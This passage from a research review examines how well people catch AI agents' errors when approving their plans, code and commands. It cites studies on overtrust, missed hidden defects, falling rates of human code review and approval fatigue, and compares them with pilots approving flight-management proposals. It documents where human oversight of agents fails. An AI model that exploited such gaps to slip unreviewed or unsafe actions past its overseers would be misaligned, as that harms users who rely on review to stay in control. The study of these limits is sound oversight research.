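A task involving two currency exchanges is a fairer test. The plan put both exchanges in one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it never completed both unless someone changed the plan. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 80 to 89 percent trusted it. The plan covered everything the user had requested, and people could find the fault only by applying what they had learned in the tutorial about how the agent carried out steps. This is an implementation conflict in which the automation does less than the user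 expects.

People who checked individual actions caught some errors that weren't visible in the plan. In a travel task with a sound plan, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't meet the user's requirements. The success rate was 3 to 6 percent when the agent acted alone and 22 to 23 percent when people could correct each action. People also made sound plans worse by editing them, lowering the average quality score from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

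### Checks that could not find the error

Unlike some of these experiments, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people checked before approving as well as what they approved. In the study, 36 programmers handed over code that an agent had written. Some of the code had defects that the supplied tests didn't catch, and the instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. In one task, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

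The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In nine of the other 43 cases, they had produced evidence of the defect but misread it or failed to repair the code. In the remaining 34, none of their recorded actions could have revealed the defect. By a strict definition, these 34 were uncritical approvals, although in 28 of them the programmers had run some check beyond the required tests. Some may also have read the code closely, which the record would not show.

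They also rarely realized that their checks had failed. In 79 percent of the cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that working developers rely on similar evidence, with some treating test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

A better display may not be enough to fix this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested one that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected.

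### Twice as many code changes, with no rise in the share reverted

The experiments were short, so they can't show what happens when an organization relies on approval for months. Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting them. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the number accepted per engineer also more than doubled. The number of changes later undone per developer rose too, but not as a share of all changes.

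Over the same period, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend across 224 organizations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 rate for AI-assisted code and to 46 percent for other code.

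The steady reversion rate doesn't show that the reviewers were still catching errors. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The rate therefore excludes security holes that nobody has found and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Suppose 5 percent of changes are defective and developers revert a fifth of those, or 1 percent of all changes. If the defective share doubles to 10 percent while developers notice and revert only a tenth of them, the reversion rate is still 1 percent. Developers could well notice a smaller share of defects when fewer people read the code.

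The rate could also have stayed flat because the AI-written code was good, or because automated reviewers caught problems that people no longer looked for. By April 2026, AI tools were reviewing about 84 percent of the changes. Hao He and colleagues also checked whether developers were more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change, and found no sign of it. Together, these results are fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show how many bad changes the reviewers approved.

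Reversions are even less informative about permission prompts, because some approved actions cannot be undone. A developer can restore an earlier version of the code, but cannot make a password secret again after the agent has sent it to someone else.

### How far the aviation results apply

We can't use pilots' detection rates in simulators to predict how many bad commands a developer will approve, because the errors and the work are too different. The reasons pilots missed errors are more useful, because pilots and agent users both approve proposals whose consequences the display doesn't show, and both make checks that can't reveal the fault. Several differences between the jobs could make these problems better or worse.

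Airline pilots have licenses and train on the aircraft they fly, while anyone can use an AI agent. This probably makes approval of agents' actions less reliable, though researchers have measured only part of the effect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed about 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so skill in the work itself may matter more than familiarity with the tool. No experiment has compared trained and licensed approvers with others.

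The number of proposals also makes the job harder. Hahn and Hansman's pilots received about 15 amendments an hour, while a coding agent can produce hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic measured this decline directly but doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

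The evidence on the length of proposals is weaker. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55 percent of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. But when Hossain and colleagues' volunteers used the log, they approved about a third of unsafe requests in the longest workflows, the same as overall. Users can also approve long tasks in stages. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people finished tasks 13.5 percent faster when they could confirm the agent's work along the way, and 81 percent preferred this to confirming only at the end. Those figures don't measure how many errors people caught.

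Agent users usually have more time than pilots and controllers, because a coding agent can wait an hour for an answer while an aircraft keeps flying. The extra time should make approval easier, but this is an inference from Olson's experiment, where time pressure did harm. None of the agent experiments varied the deadline. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but part of that difference is the time it took to make the repair. Users may also not take the time they have, as with the practitioners who skipped reviews to meet deadlines.

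Many of an agent's actions, especially edits to code, are easy to undo. Catching a bad one late is then nearly as good as catching it early, although being able to undo it doesn't help anyone spot it. This benefit is inferred, and it disappears when the agent sends a message or deletes the only copy of a file. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in live use, which is sensible only if they review them much more carefully than Anthropic's testers did.

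Unlike an FMS, an agent may be better at the task than the person approving its work. An FMS calculates faster than a pilot, but it follows fixed rules, and the pilot knows more about flying. A coding agent can write a program that its user couldn't have written. The user then has no solution of their own to compare it with, which probably makes errors harder to find. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study accepted code after understanding what it should produce but not everything it did.

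A more capable agent presumably also makes fewer errors, so a larger share of the user's objections will be false rejections. These can do harm even with a weak agent, as when people spoiled sound plans in *Plan-Then-Execute*. But these experiments didn't vary how capable the agent was compared with its reviewer, so the size of either effect is unknown. Users may still be able to judge the consequences of work they couldn't do themselves. The person with the invoices can refuse the transfer without understanding the agent's code, as long as they know that the file contains more than the totals.
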